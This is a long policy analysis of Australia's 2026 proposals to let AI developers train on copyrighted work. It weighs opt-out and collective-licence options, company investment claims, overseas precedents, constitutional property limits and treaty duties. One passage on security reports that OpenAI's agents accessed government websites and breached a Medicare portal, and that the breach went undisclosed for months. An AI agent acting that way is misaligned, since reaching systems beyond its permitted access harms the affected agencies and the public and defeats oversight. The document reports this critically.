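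Neither Information Age nor IBTimes UK explained what would count as digital protection. The usual method is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages that automated visitors should not copy. The Dubbo Photo News opinion piece *In defence of media copyright* objected that compliance is voluntary, that nobody knows who runs many of the programs that copy websites, and that fewer than 40% of the most visited domains use the file. The penalties that IBTimes UK reported would address the first objection but do little about copiers nobody can identify.

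The Hobart novelist can add a robots.txt file to a personal site, but a songwriter cannot add one to the many sites where other people have posted a recording. *Polskie muzyczne hity bezpłatną karmą AI w Australii*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, said creators would have to track where their work appeared online and how others processed it, and described this as unworkable. The Polish record industry was concerned because developers training AI in Australia could use recordings from anywhere in the world, including Poland, so its members would need to protect their music against an Australian rule.

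The collective option had been under discussion since October 2025, well before Anthropic's talks with ministers became serious. The deals option looks newer, since it was not one of the three models in the original paper and Hamilton Locke did not list it in July. Under this option, a company negotiates ordinary licences with some owners and gets something close to an exception for everyone else's work.

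This kind of hybrid suits a developer that can bargain with large owners but cannot find the small ones, which is how Anthropic had described its position to Treasury. Anthropic also told a parliamentary inquiry in September that the government could permit training through "a narrow form of conditional approval", according to The Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training* (2026). It was open to conditions including investment or support for Australian creators. Both the deals option and Good Ancestors' permit would fit that description, and the press accounts do not identify who proposed the deals option.

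The number of deals required would matter a great deal to rights holders. If the law required 30 and 200 organisations could offer one, each would be negotiating with a developer that could go elsewhere. An owner who had not opted out would be in an especially weak position, because the developer could use the work for free after making the required number of deals. A large publisher could protect its archive first and then sell access to it. The News/Media Alliance complained that everyone else would have to opt out or be among "the lucky few" the developers chose.

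On the other hand, requiring a set number of deals would produce at least some. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music, says no major AI platform has asked it for a licence in four years. Developers that train in the United States can use Australian songs without approaching it, and a rule that made agreements a condition of training in Australia would give them a reason to seek a licence. This benefit would go mainly to organisations large enough to count towards the total, and only if developers chose to train in Australia.

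### Who supplied the link to investment

Information Age's report began by saying that the government was considering the change "as it works to attract investment from American tech giants", and attributed this to the tabled documents. The article does not show that the slides gave investment as the reason for the proposals, though a reader could easily conclude that they did. It quotes the slides' title, the phrase about digital protection and some of the principles, and none of these mentions investment. The words about attracting investment are the reporter's own, and probably rest on other news from that week that the article covers, such as OpenAI's meetings with officials and Anthropic's first Australian data centre deal. The word "as" is also ambiguous, since it can mean "while" or "because".

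Information Age reported three principles, "compensation", "control" and "certainty for all stakeholders, including AI companies". The third comes closest to a statement about investment, because Treasury officials had expected Anthropic to make its investment depend on such clarity. The officials who adopted this principle must have known what AI companies said they would do in return. Still, certainty is an ordinary aim for any copyright reform, and Rowland had used the same word in October 2025 to explain why refusing an exception was good for creators.

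The title of the slides is a smaller clue. In July, Ayres repeatedly said that data centre investment would happen "on Australia's terms", and the title uses almost the same words for a copyright consultation. This suggests that officials saw the consultation as part of the same policy, but a slogan is weak evidence of a motive. Ayres's remark about "a certain platform for investment" is stronger evidence because he was speaking about this consultation. He made it about two months before the slides became public, so it shows that investment was one aim of the process, but not that officials designed either option to attract it.

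Opponents were more certain. In *The great betrayal*, the Booker Prize-winning novelist Richard Flanagan argued that American companies had persuaded the government their offer of investment would soon expire. He suggested that a government with falling poll numbers saw data centres as a "sugar hit" for the economy before the next election. He gave no inside information about the government's reasons. He was also wrong that no other country had made a similar law, since the European Union has had an exception with an opt-out since 2019 and Singapore has one without. His better point was that the companies would probably build data centres wherever they could, so the threat to leave might be a bluff.

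The News/Media Alliance likewise warned Albanese against accepting permanently weaker protection "in exchange for speculative AI investments". The warning reflects its members' fears and is not evidence that the government had agreed to such a bargain.

### The options compared with the promises

The table compares the options, as the press reported them, with Albanese's promise and with Rowland's refusal of an exception that would have required neither payment nor permission.

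| Option | October 2025 refusal | July promise: control over use | July promise: control over price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals option | Conflicts for owners without a deal, whose work is free to use unless they opt out | Only by opting out | Only by opting out, or by being one of the owners the developer bargains with |
| Collective option | Compatible, if owners are paid | By opting out; members also have a say through their society | The society or central body sets or negotiates it; an owner who disagrees can opt out |

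The deals option conflicts seriously with the refusal because some copyright owners would receive nothing. Rowland had said that creators had a right to be "fairly remunerated", as Information Age's *Govt rules out AI copyright exemption for tech giants* reported in 2025. A defender could say that the option is not free, because the developer has to pay for the required deals, but a deal with News Corp, for example, would not pay other owners, such as a novelist in Hobart.

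The collective option is easier to reconcile with the refusal, because Rowland announced at the same time that the government would examine paid collective licensing. Whether it honours the July promise is much more doubtful. A non-member artist who did nothing would have no say in whether a company could use their work or what it should pay. To claim that this artist controls the price, the government would have to argue that being able to withdraw from a licence is the same as setting its terms.

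Albanese's promise was therefore harder to keep than Rowland's, and may have been impossible to keep in full even under the existing law. He promised artists control, but a publisher or record label often owns the rights and can license a work to an AI company without the author's agreement if the contract allows it. Neither option would change that. Ayres gave the most precise assurance, saying that copyright protections would stay exactly as they were. Both options contradict this, because each would let companies copy works in Australia that they now need permission to use.

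The Digital Creators Coalition accused the government of reversing itself "in the span of a month" by announcing these proposals. The tabling came two months after the speech, and Pocock, not the government, disclosed the proposals. The coalition was right that they differed greatly from what Albanese had led artists to expect.

### "An opt-out bolted on"

Pocock told the Senate that the plan "flips the protection on copyright" and that the government was saying one thing in public and another in consultation. According to Information Age, Shadow Attorney-General Michaelia Cash called the plan "a text and data mining exception with ..." and exactly what the government said it had ruled out.

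Cash's description is accurate for the deals option, which resembles the European Union's exception. The exception would apply only after a developer had made some deals, but the developer could then copy everyone else's unprotected work. The description fits the collective option less well because owners would be entitled to payment, and lawyers normally call such an arrangement a licence. An owner who cares only about permission may see little difference between the two options.

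Cash wanted the government to enforce the existing law and make AI companies negotiate with all rights holders. That would preserve owners' right to refuse, but it would not solve the problem of owners whom developers cannot find. Enforcement in Australia also does not cover training done in Oregon.

The government replied that it was still consulting. IBTimes UK reported that Rowland's office said the options were meant to give creators control and fair pay. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles denied that OpenAI had issued an ultimatum. Rowland had said in 2025 that the government would "not be entertaining" a text-and-data-mining exception, and asking rights holders for their views on the deals option comes close to entertaining one. A consultation slide is not a decision, however, and officials often test ideas that ministers later reject. In its reply, the government did not explain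 whether it considered an opt-out to be control, which was the main question.

In a September interview with the journalist David Speers, Albanese also did not confirm whether writers would have to opt out to keep their work out of training, according to Head Topics' *Australian AI Regulation*. Head Topics is a news aggregator, and this item plainly favours the artists' campaign, so it is a weak source for his exact position. If the account is right, Albanese passed up an easy opportunity to say that artists would have to give permission first.

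### The trip to the United States

Albanese was due to leave for the United States on Friday 18 September, three days after Pocock tabled the slides. Information Age reported that he would hold talks with technology companies and was expected to address the United Nations in New York about regulating technology. He said working with partners overseas would help Australia make the most of AI "the Australian way".

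The report of his plans does not mention copyright as an agenda item and cannot show what he and the companies discussed, although the timing encouraged the idea that he was taking a copyright offer to America. They could also have discussed copyright without the trip. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly met Australian officials that same week, and Anthropic had been talking to ministers' offices since at least February.

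Pressure from American companies is well documented, but the ministers' interviews, the press accounts of the slides and the foreign groups' letters contain no evidence that US officials asked Australia to change its copyright law. The closest thing to such evidence is an accusation Pocock made at a parliamentary hearing. According to the Russian news report *Google и OpenAI требуют от Австралии обойти авторское право* (2026), Pocock told the AI companies that they were big and powerful, had President Trump on their side and were dictating terms to every Australian. Pocock was describing the companies' political backing and did not cite any request from Washington.

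Jeff Bleich, a former US ambassador to Australia, was working for Anthropic by July, and Jayes told Ayres that Bleich had said he respected Australia's right to set its own rules. Bleich was speaking for Anthropic, not the United States. American officials could have raised copyright privately. Albanese had said in July that he would consult trading partners about the new standards, which would give those officials a chance to do so.

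It is unclear what the US government would have asked for. American AI companies wanted Australia to relax its law, but American publishers had works to protect. The News/Media Alliance told Albanese that the proposals would put Australia out of step with the United States, where developers could not count on unlimited free use of copyrighted material. Treasury had noted that the White House was leaving the question of training to the American courts.

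## Whether copyright law decides where AI companies invest

Relaxing copyright law would attract investment only if the existing law was keeping it out. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft commented on this in September and October 2026, in interviews, in submissions to Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, or at the committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October. They asked for different things, and in the press accounts none of them promised to build a training centre if the law changed.

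### What the companies said

OpenAI set the firmest condition. Its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told The Australian that the company could not build a training centre in Australia under the existing law. Mediaweek reported that she called copyright a "gating problem" and said OpenAI was not ready to discuss such a centre, including its energy needs, until it got past that problem.

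According to O'Leary, an OpenAI training centre required a change in the law, but that change would only let the company start talks about energy, which could also fail. Neither remark commits OpenAI to spending anything.

The Australian presented the interview as an ultimatum, which Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it was not. O'Leary said that OpenAI would not go ahead without a change to the law, but she was talking about only one kind of project. The company kept the agreement it had signed under the existing law to use a planned data centre in Sydney.

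According to a columnist in Dubbo Photo News, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a much broader warning that copyright would determine whether AI companies invested billions in Australia at all. The columnist opposes the companies and does not quote Kwon. Taken literally, the warning is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own deal in Sydney, so Kwon may have meant only investment in training AI models.

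OpenAI asked in its submission for "a balanced copyright framework that allows models to learn from publicly available information", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It also offered rights holders opportunities to collaborate. Publicly available information can still be under copyright. For example, this wording would let OpenAI copy a short story from its author's website even if the author had not agreed to collaborate.

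Anthropic asked for less, accepting that the government had ruled out a broad exception and proposing its narrow conditional approval instead. It said it was open to considering investment as one of the conditions, which treated investment as something the government could demand in return for permission to train. This is the clearest public statement of a trade by any of the four companies, although Anthropic offered only to consider the condition, not to accept it.

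Anthropic also cited national security, according to *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026), an AAP report in The Queenslander. It wrote that criminals and hostile governments were using advanced AI for attacks and that Australia needed advanced AI to defend itself, which included letting companies train their most capable models in the country. It said copyright was preventing this and asked for targeted exemptions, similar to the opt-out model the government was considering.

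The security argument is weaker than it looks, because a defence agency can run a model on secure Australian servers wherever the developer trained it. Australia does have reason to worry about depending on foreign models. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the same inquiry recounts that in June 2026 the United States briefly restricted the most advanced ones to its own nationals, and Australian researchers and companies lost access. But an American company would presumably also have to obey American export controls on a model it had trained in Queensland. Local training would protect Australia from another cut-off only if the country also gained a firm right to use the models trained there.

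*Google и OpenAI требуют от Австралии обойти авторское право*, a Russian article, gives the fullest press account of Google's testimony on copyright. Roxanne Carter, Google's government affairs manager, told the committee she could not see how AI development could happen if the company needed permission from everyone in advance. She also said training served the public interest. These are arguments against requiring permission in any country, and they give no particular reason to invest in Australia.

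Microsoft warned, much less firmly than O'Leary, that uncertainty about copyright might lead large technology companies to forgo investing in Australia. Copyright was one of several complaints from Microsoft and Google. The Queenslander, previewing the hearing, reported that both companies argued that over-regulation in general could make Australia unattractive to investors. Google wanted existing laws to cover AI, sector by sector, and said that separate Australian rules could raise export costs and delay access to new technology.

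All four had a reason to ask for a favourable law even if they planned to build nothing. In IBTimes UK's *Kylie Minogue and Nick Cave's Music Used to Train AI Without Consent*, John Phelan, who runs the International Confederation of Music Publishers, said that the cost of developing AI and the lawsuits in the United States could be driving companies to look for somewhere to do business without licences. He speaks for the publishers and was guessing at their opponents' motives. Still, an AI company could cite an Australian exception as an example to other governments. The exception would also give it a fallback, but that would bring training to Australia only if American courts restricted fair use.

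### Projects announced under the existing law

American companies already had large data centre projects in Australia while they were making these arguments. The sums in four announcements since the start of 2025 include very different things.

| Companies | Announced | Amount | Firm or planned | Purpose | Does it depend on a copyright change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | June 2025 | A$20 billion over five years | Company commitment | Cloud computing and AI services | No condition announced |
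| Firmus and CDC Data Centres, with American chip designer Nvidia | October 2025 | A$4.5 billion at first, potentially A$73.3 billion | Initial stage announced; the rest is potential | AI computing for hire | No condition announced |
| OpenAI and NextDC | December 2025 | About A$7 billion for the site | Planned; OpenAI has agreed to buy capacity | Running AI models | The site does not; OpenAI says training would |
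| Anthropic and Zerra DC | September 2026 | A$32 billion for the whole hub; value of Anthropic's lease not public | Planned; no council approval when announced | Running Claude models | The lease does not; training there would |

Adding these amounts together would give a misleading total. Anthropic would lease only part of the hub that the Singaporean developer Zerra DC has proposed for Queensland's Western Downs, and most of the Firmus figure depends on later stages. The Queensland lease may also supply some of the capacity that Anthropic sought in its earlier US$15 billion plan, so including both could count the same building twice.

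Even the projects with a named customer were uncertain. The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* described OpenAI as involved in building a massive data centre outside Sydney. But LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, covering the same hearing, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both still awaiting clearance for their sites. Developers were planning the sites, and the two companies had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power.

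The agreements are good evidence that copyright law does not stop AI companies from using Australian data centres to run their models. OpenAI and NextDC announced their deal about six weeks after Attorney-General Michelle Rowland refused a text-and-data-mining exception. Anthropic agreed to its lease while the law still prevented it from training models there, and Information Age reported that Anthropic would use the site to run its models unless the law changed.

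The deals are much weaker evidence about training. If a company cannot lawfully train in Australia without permission, its lease does not show whether it would train there if it could. Some companies may also have signed hoping that the law would change before their buildings opened. Anthropic had been lobbying for such a change since at least the start of 2026, so its lease does not prove that it had given up on training in Australia.

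It also matters whether allowing training would increase investment or only change how the machines are used. Suppose a company leases 500 megawatts in Queensland to run its models, and Parliament then permits training. If the company moves 200 megawatts of that capacity to training, Australia gets no new building, and any gain has to come from the training itself. If it leases another 300 megawatts for training, the change in the law has attracted new investment. In their public statements, the companies do not distinguish between these cases, and a government weighing a concession should count only the additional lease as extra construction.

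Training may well need capacity that inference would not. How much inference a company wants to do in Australia depends on how many customers it can usefully serve from there, while training can use whatever power and chips are available. This is the best reason to expect some additional building, but it is not enough to estimate how much.

### Energy, land, chips and security

Pinsent Masons expects copyright to influence demand for Australian data centres, along with energy prices, available land and network connections, but does not rank these factors. Australia promotes its renewable energy potential and its large areas of uninhabited land. These are attractive for both training and inference, and would remain so under the existing Copyright Act.

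Energy supply and planning approval can also delay a project. OpenAI had not yet discussed the energy requirements of a training centre, so nobody could know whether the centre would get enough power at an acceptable price. The Zerra hub needed local approval, which had nothing to do with copyright. Data centre operators in Australia had already said that reliable energy, grid connections and planning would decide whether Anthropic's larger plan succeeded.

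Copyright could be an obstacle to investment without deciding where a company invests. Suppose that a year of training would cost a company US$2 billion in Texas and US$2.2 billion in Queensland, before any legal costs. If the company also expected US$1 billion in copyright claims in Queensland, it would choose Texas. Removing the claims would cut the Queensland cost by almost a third, but Texas would still be cheaper. The company would choose Queensland only if something else also changed, such as a long wait for a grid connection in Texas or an American ruling that made training there more expensive.

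These numbers are invented. Power shortages in the United States may already be pushing companies to look abroad. Officials said Anthropic had placed Australia high on its list of foreign data centre locations. The investment argument is most plausible for a company that has already decided it must train some models outside the United States, because copyright could then determine whether it chooses Australia or another country with plenty of power.

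A training centre also needs many advanced chips. American companies design most of them, and the US government can restrict their export. Scott Farquhar, who argued for a copyright exception in 2025, listed access to chips as one of Australia's strengths. The restrictions on American models in June 2026 showed that an ally's access depends on US government decisions. Amending Australian copyright law would not affect those decisions.

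By October, security had also become a political problem for the companies. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. In June, an agent breached one of these, a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs it until September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon conceded the company should have told the affected organisations much sooner, and that committee chair Jo Briskey called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

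The breaches gave the government a reason to attach stricter conditions to an Australian data centre, though they did not make one more expensive. They also made it harder to present a concession on copyright as a favour to a trusted partner. Kwon flew from the United States to appear before the committee and began with an apology.

### Singapore and Japan

Companies often point to countries that have already changed their law. techUK (2026), the British technology industry's trade association, argued that the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union had created more predictable conditions for developing AI and investing in it. It gave no figures for investment before and after the changes, so its argument does not show that they attracted developers.

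Japan amended its Copyright Act in 2018 to allow copying for data analysis, including commercial analysis, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore's 2021 exception also covers commercial analysis, but the user must have lawful access to the material. Neither country lets owners opt out. If permissive copyright law were enough to attract AI training, both countries should have attracted more of it than most.

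The distribution of the world's AI computing capacity does not suggest that copyright exceptions have a large effect on where companies invest. Japan and Singapore both have exceptions, but in the Productivity Commission's figures for May 2025 they shared about 7% of capacity with Australia, Britain and every other country outside the United States, China and the European Union. The figures cover all AI computing and reflect the size of each economy and the fact that most of the leading developers are American, so they cannot show how much capacity Japan or Singapore would have had without an exception. They do show that an exception does not by itself make a country a major base for AI.

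Singapore also shows that other limits can matter more than copyright law. Its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the power and land they used, and it rationed new capacity when approvals resumed in 2022. The copyright exception came into force during that pause, so developers were free to copy works for training but could not get approval to build a large new data centre for it. Australia has far more land and energy, so removing the legal barrier could have a greater effect there.

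The Singaporean government also plans to invest over A$1.13 billion in public AI research through 2030, according to the Australian Academy of Science. If AI development grows in Singapore, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth came from the copyright exception and how much from this funding.

According to IBTimes UK, Phelan counted 62 countries that had considered changing their copyright law. He said that all of them except Australia had so far stopped short of letting companies mine copyrighted works commercially or reducing owners' rights. He must have meant recent changes, because Japan, Singapore and the European Union had all acted by 2021. His claim suggests that Australia was under no immediate pressure from other countries loosening their laws, but he is a campaigner, and the claim would need checking country by country.

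### Britain and the missing evidence

Britain had the same argument a little earlier. In December 2024 its government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out. OpenAI supported reform and, in *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (2025), presented its recommendations as a way to make the country "the AI capital of Europe". The company was linking copyright to a country's prospects in AI well before O'Leary did so in Australia. OpenAI may weigh copyright when it chooses locations, or it may make the same case wherever a government is reviewing the law.

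Only 3% of the more than 10,000 people who responded to the UK consultation supported the proposed opt-out, according to Stan (2026), in *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia*. People with strong views are the most likely to answer a consultation, so this figure does not measure British opinion in general. It is also not evidence about investment.

A House of Lords committee considered the economic case and reported on 6 March 2026 that weakening copyright would be a "poor bet". It questioned the industry's claim that a commercial exception would greatly expand the AI sector. In Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse*, committee chair Barbara Keeley called weakening copyright to lure the biggest American companies "a race to the bottom". techUK replied that the committee's approach would restrict training in Britain, which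 conflicted with the committee's wish for more British-controlled AI.

Twelve days later, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall announced that the British government no longer had a preferred option. The government's formal reply to the Lords confirmed that it had stopped favouring a broad exception with an opt-out, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*. Keeley welcomed the reply but asked ministers to rule out a new exception for commercial research too, which suggests she thought one was still possible.

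Britain does not yet offer a useful test of whether refusing an exception drives investment away. Its policy was still unsettled in October, when Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture, wrote to the minister for creative industries. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she observed that the government had not set out what regulation it intended, and asked which minister was responsible for the subject. Investors could not have known what the law would become. The British government had also announced a £1.1 billion plan to build domestic computing capacity, so any new data centres might be due more to public money than to copyright law.

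The closest available estimate of how copyright law affects investment is Europe Economics' forecast for Britain. Europe Economics predicted a gain that the Productivity Commission considered very modest. It did not observe companies moving their training after a change in the law, and its estimate covers many activities besides building data centres.

An Australian study would instead have to estimate how much AI training would happen in Australia under each of the proposed licences and exceptions, how much would happen without any change, and how much creators would lose in licence fees. The companies could supply some of the missing evidence, such as which sites they had rejected and why. But they would have an interest in exaggerating the importance of copyright, so the government would need to see the underlying documents.

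### Jobs, tax and imports

Even if a change in the law attracted a training centre, Australia would receive much less than the headline cost. Imported equipment adds nothing directly to GDP, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import. If a centre cost A$10 billion and A$6 billion of that went on imported chips and other equipment, building it would directly add at most A$4 billion to GDP. The gain would be smaller if the builders and electricians would otherwise have worked on other Australian projects.

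Most of the jobs at a training centre would be in construction and would end when the site opened. The centre would then need technicians, security guards and maintenance workers, much like an inference centre, which runs finished models. The researchers who design the model can work in San Francisco and control the machines remotely. A company would bring research jobs to Australia only if it chose to or the government required it, and the government could require the same of inference centres.

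Tax is harder to predict, because a company sells nothing to the public while it is training a model. The American parent might pay its Australian subsidiary to use the centre and collect the revenue from customers elsewhere. Suppose the centre costs A$1 billion a year to run and the parent pays that amount plus 8%. The subsidiary would make a profit of A$80 million and, at Australia's 30% company tax rate, pay A$24 million in tax. The landlord, electricity suppliers and workers would also pay tax, but most of the profit from a successful model would go to the parent.

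To keep more of the benefit in Australia, the Australian Academy of Science proposes a levy in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*. AI companies, large cloud companies and data centre operators would pay 2.5% of their revenue to fund public computing. On the subsidiary's A$1.08 billion in the example above, the levy would raise A$27 million a year, slightly more than the subsidiary's company tax. It would also make operating in Australia a little more expensive, and a company free to train elsewhere would take that into account.

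Cheap access to computing might be more valuable to Australian researchers than the tax. The Academy wants specialised models for problems such as bushfires, health care and damage to the Great Barrier Reef, which it says the companies building the leading models do not prioritise. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) records that the parliamentary committee considered seeking local jobs, training and computing access from both data centre developers and their tenants. The government could seek all of these from an inference centre without changing copyright law.

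Unlike an inference centre, a training centre might still help Australian engineers learn how to manage a very large training run and give officials some influence over how a company tested a model before releasing it. Industry Minister Tim Ayres had made much the same argument in July. These benefits would depend on the terms the government negotiated, because hosting the machines would not by itself give Australia any control over the model.

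### Whether the companies could buy licences

Rights holders deny that Australia has to choose between copyright and AI training. Dean Ormston, chief executive of the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, told Information Age that his organisation wanted AI training in Australia if developers licensed the music properly. "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," he said. He also said investment conditional on a country rewriting its intellectual property law "is not investment". A data centre built on those terms would still be an investment, but Ormston was right that a conditional offer is not yet a commitment.

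The companies answer that there are too many copyright owners to license from. Jeff Bleich, the former US ambassador who represents Anthropic, told the inquiry, "You can't license the entire internet." The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national broadcaster, called that kind of argument a fallacy, saying in its submission that it handled large volumes of copyright material and many contracts on a far smaller budget than the AI companies had.

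The ABC's example shows that a large number of contracts need not be prohibitive. It is less convincing for the open web, because a broadcaster generally knows which songs or pictures it wants and can leave out those whose owners it cannot find. An AI developer that collects pages from millions of websites would have to identify the owners first. The columnist in Dubbo Photo News proposed a partial solution in which AI companies deal with large media businesses directly and with smaller ones through their associations. Country Press Australia alone represents 107 publishers and 237 newspapers. The columnist also counted more than 200 announcements of licensing deals worldwide, covering over 8,000 media companies. These arrangements do not help a developer license a personal blog whose owner belongs to no association.

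Existing Australian agreements are only partly relevant. Copyright Agency licensed Commonwealth Bank to use news articles, research papers and book extracts in its workplace AI tools, and the fees go to creators and publishers. That licence covers staff use of AI, not the training of a large model. Copyright Agency's *Australian AI startups committed to paying Australians for their content* (2025) is more relevant because it names two local developers, Maincode and Sovereign Australia AI, that had publicly committed to paying for the Australian content they used. They had not necessarily paid for any yet, but their position shows that a developer can want to train in Australia and accept that it should pay.

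The American companies may object to the principle of paying as well as to the paperwork. According to Tobitt (2026), in *Google IP boss*, Carter told the House of Lords committee in January 2026 that Google did not believe it should license material that was freely available on the open web. It was willing to pay for access to archives, specialised datasets and work that owners had withheld from training. Bleich similarly argued in Australia that people could already view and study information online and that training was essentially the same activity.

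If the difficulty for developers is finding millions of copyright owners, an extended collective licence could solve it while still requiring developers to pay. But a company that believes it should not pay for open web material at all will reject any licence, however simple, and prefer to train where that material is free. Anthropic's submission suggests that it might accept some form of payment or support for creators. Google's testimony in London suggests that it would resist paying for most of the web. OpenAI's submission is too general to show which position it holds.

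Britain's culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the Lords committee that licensing deals worked very well for the bigger players but not necessarily for smaller ones. An offer from APRA AMCOS to negotiate a price therefore addresses part of the companies' case. It would let a developer train lawfully in Queensland on a large catalogue of music, but not on the rest of the web. Without a law covering owners it could not find, the developer would have to train on less.

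## Legal costs, the parliamentary report and the coming bill, October to December 2026

The government was weighing its copyright options amid expectations that AI could attract A$150 billion in data centre investment over the next decade, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). That figure covers all data centres, so it does not measure how much investment a change in copyright law would bring. From October, opponents put more emphasis on the risk that letting companies train AI on copyrighted work by default could lead to a constitutional challenge in Australia and a trade dispute with the United States.

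### Whether the law would take property

Section 51(xxxi) of the Constitution gives the federal Parliament power to make laws for "the acquisition of property on just terms". *Litigation notes No. 22*, published by the Australian Government Solicitor, which acts for the Commonwealth, explains that the section also limits that power. If Parliament takes property from someone, or lets somebody else take it, the terms must be fair, which usually means fair compensation.

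The constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey and others argue that, under this rule, a law allowing AI training by default might take property from copyright owners and expose the Commonwealth to compensation claims. Coalition senators and music industry representatives also warned that an opt-out could amount to the state taking property, according to UA.News' *Artists from Albanese's district oppose AI opt-out model*, which summarises a Guardian report.

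Copyright is a form of property, and it includes the right to refuse a copy or charge for one. If the new law lets a developer copy stories from a Hobart novelist's personal website without asking, the novelist loses that right for AI training in Australia. That is hard to call just if the novelist receives nothing in return.

If a novelist won this argument, the law would usually be invalid as far as it takes the property, but the novelist would not automatically receive money. Parliament often guards against invalidity by adding a clause that promises reasonable compensation for any acquisition. The law then remains valid, but the bill has to specify whether the Commonwealth or the AI company pays the compensation.

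The Commonwealth has a good record in such cases. In *Phonographic Performance Company of Australia Limited v Commonwealth of Australia* (2012), the High Court unanimously upheld a compulsory licence that lets radio stations broadcast sound recordings for a capped fee. The record companies' collecting society had argued that the cap took its members' property on unjust terms. The government, the ABC and the commercial stations replied that the law before 1968 gave record companies no right over broadcasts, according to *High Court upholds 1 cap on broadcast royalties for sound recordings*, by the copyright law firm Simpsons. The court found that the companies' rights came from the Copyright Act 1968 and had been subject to the licence and the cap from the start, so the cap had taken nothing from the companies.

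That reasoning would help the government with future works. If Parliament changes the law in 2027, copyright in a novel written in 2028 will be subject to the new limit from the start. The reasoning helps much less with a novel from 2015, whose author already has a right to refuse. Developers want existing works at least as much as future ones, so the case does not settle the question.

The Commonwealth also won the challenge to plain cigarette packaging in 2012. AGS reports that all six judges in the majority found no "acquisition", because nobody gained a benefit in the nature of property when the tobacco companies lost the use of their branding. The government could argue that an AI company would gain only a freedom to copy, not ownership of any part of the novel. In the 1993 case that defeated the levy on blank tapes, a majority of the High Court took much the same view of a rule that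 let people copy recordings at home.

AI training is a harder case for the government than home taping, because the benefit would go to a few companies that met particular conditions. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a parliamentary committee it understood the government was considering something "close to a form of statutory authorisation with conditions attached". An authorisation that only some companies can obtain looks more like a licence than a general freedom does. An exception open to everyone might therefore be safer constitutionally than a conditional one, although it would be worse for creators.

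Payment would also strengthen the government's defence. In its submissions in the radio case, the Commonwealth of Australia (2011) argued that the licence was valid under Parliament's copyright power, and that if it did acquire property, it did so on just terms. The government could make the same fallback argument for the collective option in the September slides, because owners would be paid. The argument would be much weaker for the deals option, which would leave many owners with nothing. The government could reply that owners who can opt out have not really lost anything, but this would be less convincing if they could not opt out in practice.

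Nobody can be sure how the High Court would rule. Simpsons advised in *High Court clears the air on plain packaging laws* that any new copyright exception should be checked for this problem. The collective option looks defensible if the fees are fair, but the deals option carries a real risk.

The uncertainty could itself put off investors, since the AI companies have asked for certainty. If a company trained a model in Queensland under the new law and the High Court later held that law invalid, the copying would have needed permission all along. A cautious company might wait for the ruling before building anything.

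### What the treaties require

International copyright treaties let countries make exceptions that pass a three-step test. An exception must be confined to certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The test appears in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and in the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States, which took effect in 2005.

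In its November letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the Digital Creators Coalition said the proposals raised "serious concerns" under the trade agreement's rules on copyright protection, exceptions and freedom of contract. It also argued that the proposals breach or impair two World Intellectual Property Organization treaties. The letter gives little detail, so readers have to work out its case from the test.

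The deals option would have the most trouble with the second step. Selling access for AI training is becoming an ordinary way to earn money from a newspaper archive or a music catalogue, and a rule that lets developers copy the same material for free competes with those sales. An exception that covers nearly everything online is also hard to call a special case, as the first step requires, although it would be limited to one purpose. The collective option has a better chance on the third step because a fee reduces the harm to owners.

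Supporters of a change can point to the European Union, Japan and Singapore, which accept the same test and all allow commercial data mining. Singapore is their most useful precedent because it also has a free trade agreement with the United States. The coalition concedes that a few countries have such exceptions but argues that far more have rejected them, naming Chile, Colombia, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Countries have adopted these exceptions without immediate retaliation, but that does not prove the exceptions comply with the test, because compliance is tested only if another government complains.

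Only governments can bring these cases, so an American publisher cannot sue Australia in an Australian court for breaking the trade agreement. The penalties can also be small. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel found that an American law failed the three-step test because it let many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The United States kept the law and paid US$3.3 million to cover three years.

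It is unclear whether the US government would complain about Australia. The coalition writes that the US government, the creative industries and the technology sector all opposed a statutory licence for AI training that India considered in 2026, and that India has not gone ahead with it. The coalition was campaigning against such licences, so readers should treat its account with some caution. If it is right, the US government may be more likely to object to a scheme that makes American AI companies pay than to one that lets them copy for free.

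### A fund for Australians alone

The treaties also require national treatment, which means a country must protect foreign authors at least as well as its own. The coalition says a fund for Australians harmed by the new rules would be a further breach of the agreement with the United States. A developer in Queensland would copy American novels as well as Australian ones. If the law removed both authors' right to refuse but compensated only the Australian, it would treat the American worse for the same loss.

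Paying Australian and foreign copyright owners at the same rate would make a fund much less attractive to Australian creators. The fund that Senator David Pocock's office heard about in June was supposedly worth A$350 million a year. If Australian works made up 2% of the training material, a hypothetical but not unreasonable share, Australians would get A$7 million a year. For Australians to receive the full A$350 million, the fund would need to pay out A$17.5 billion a year.

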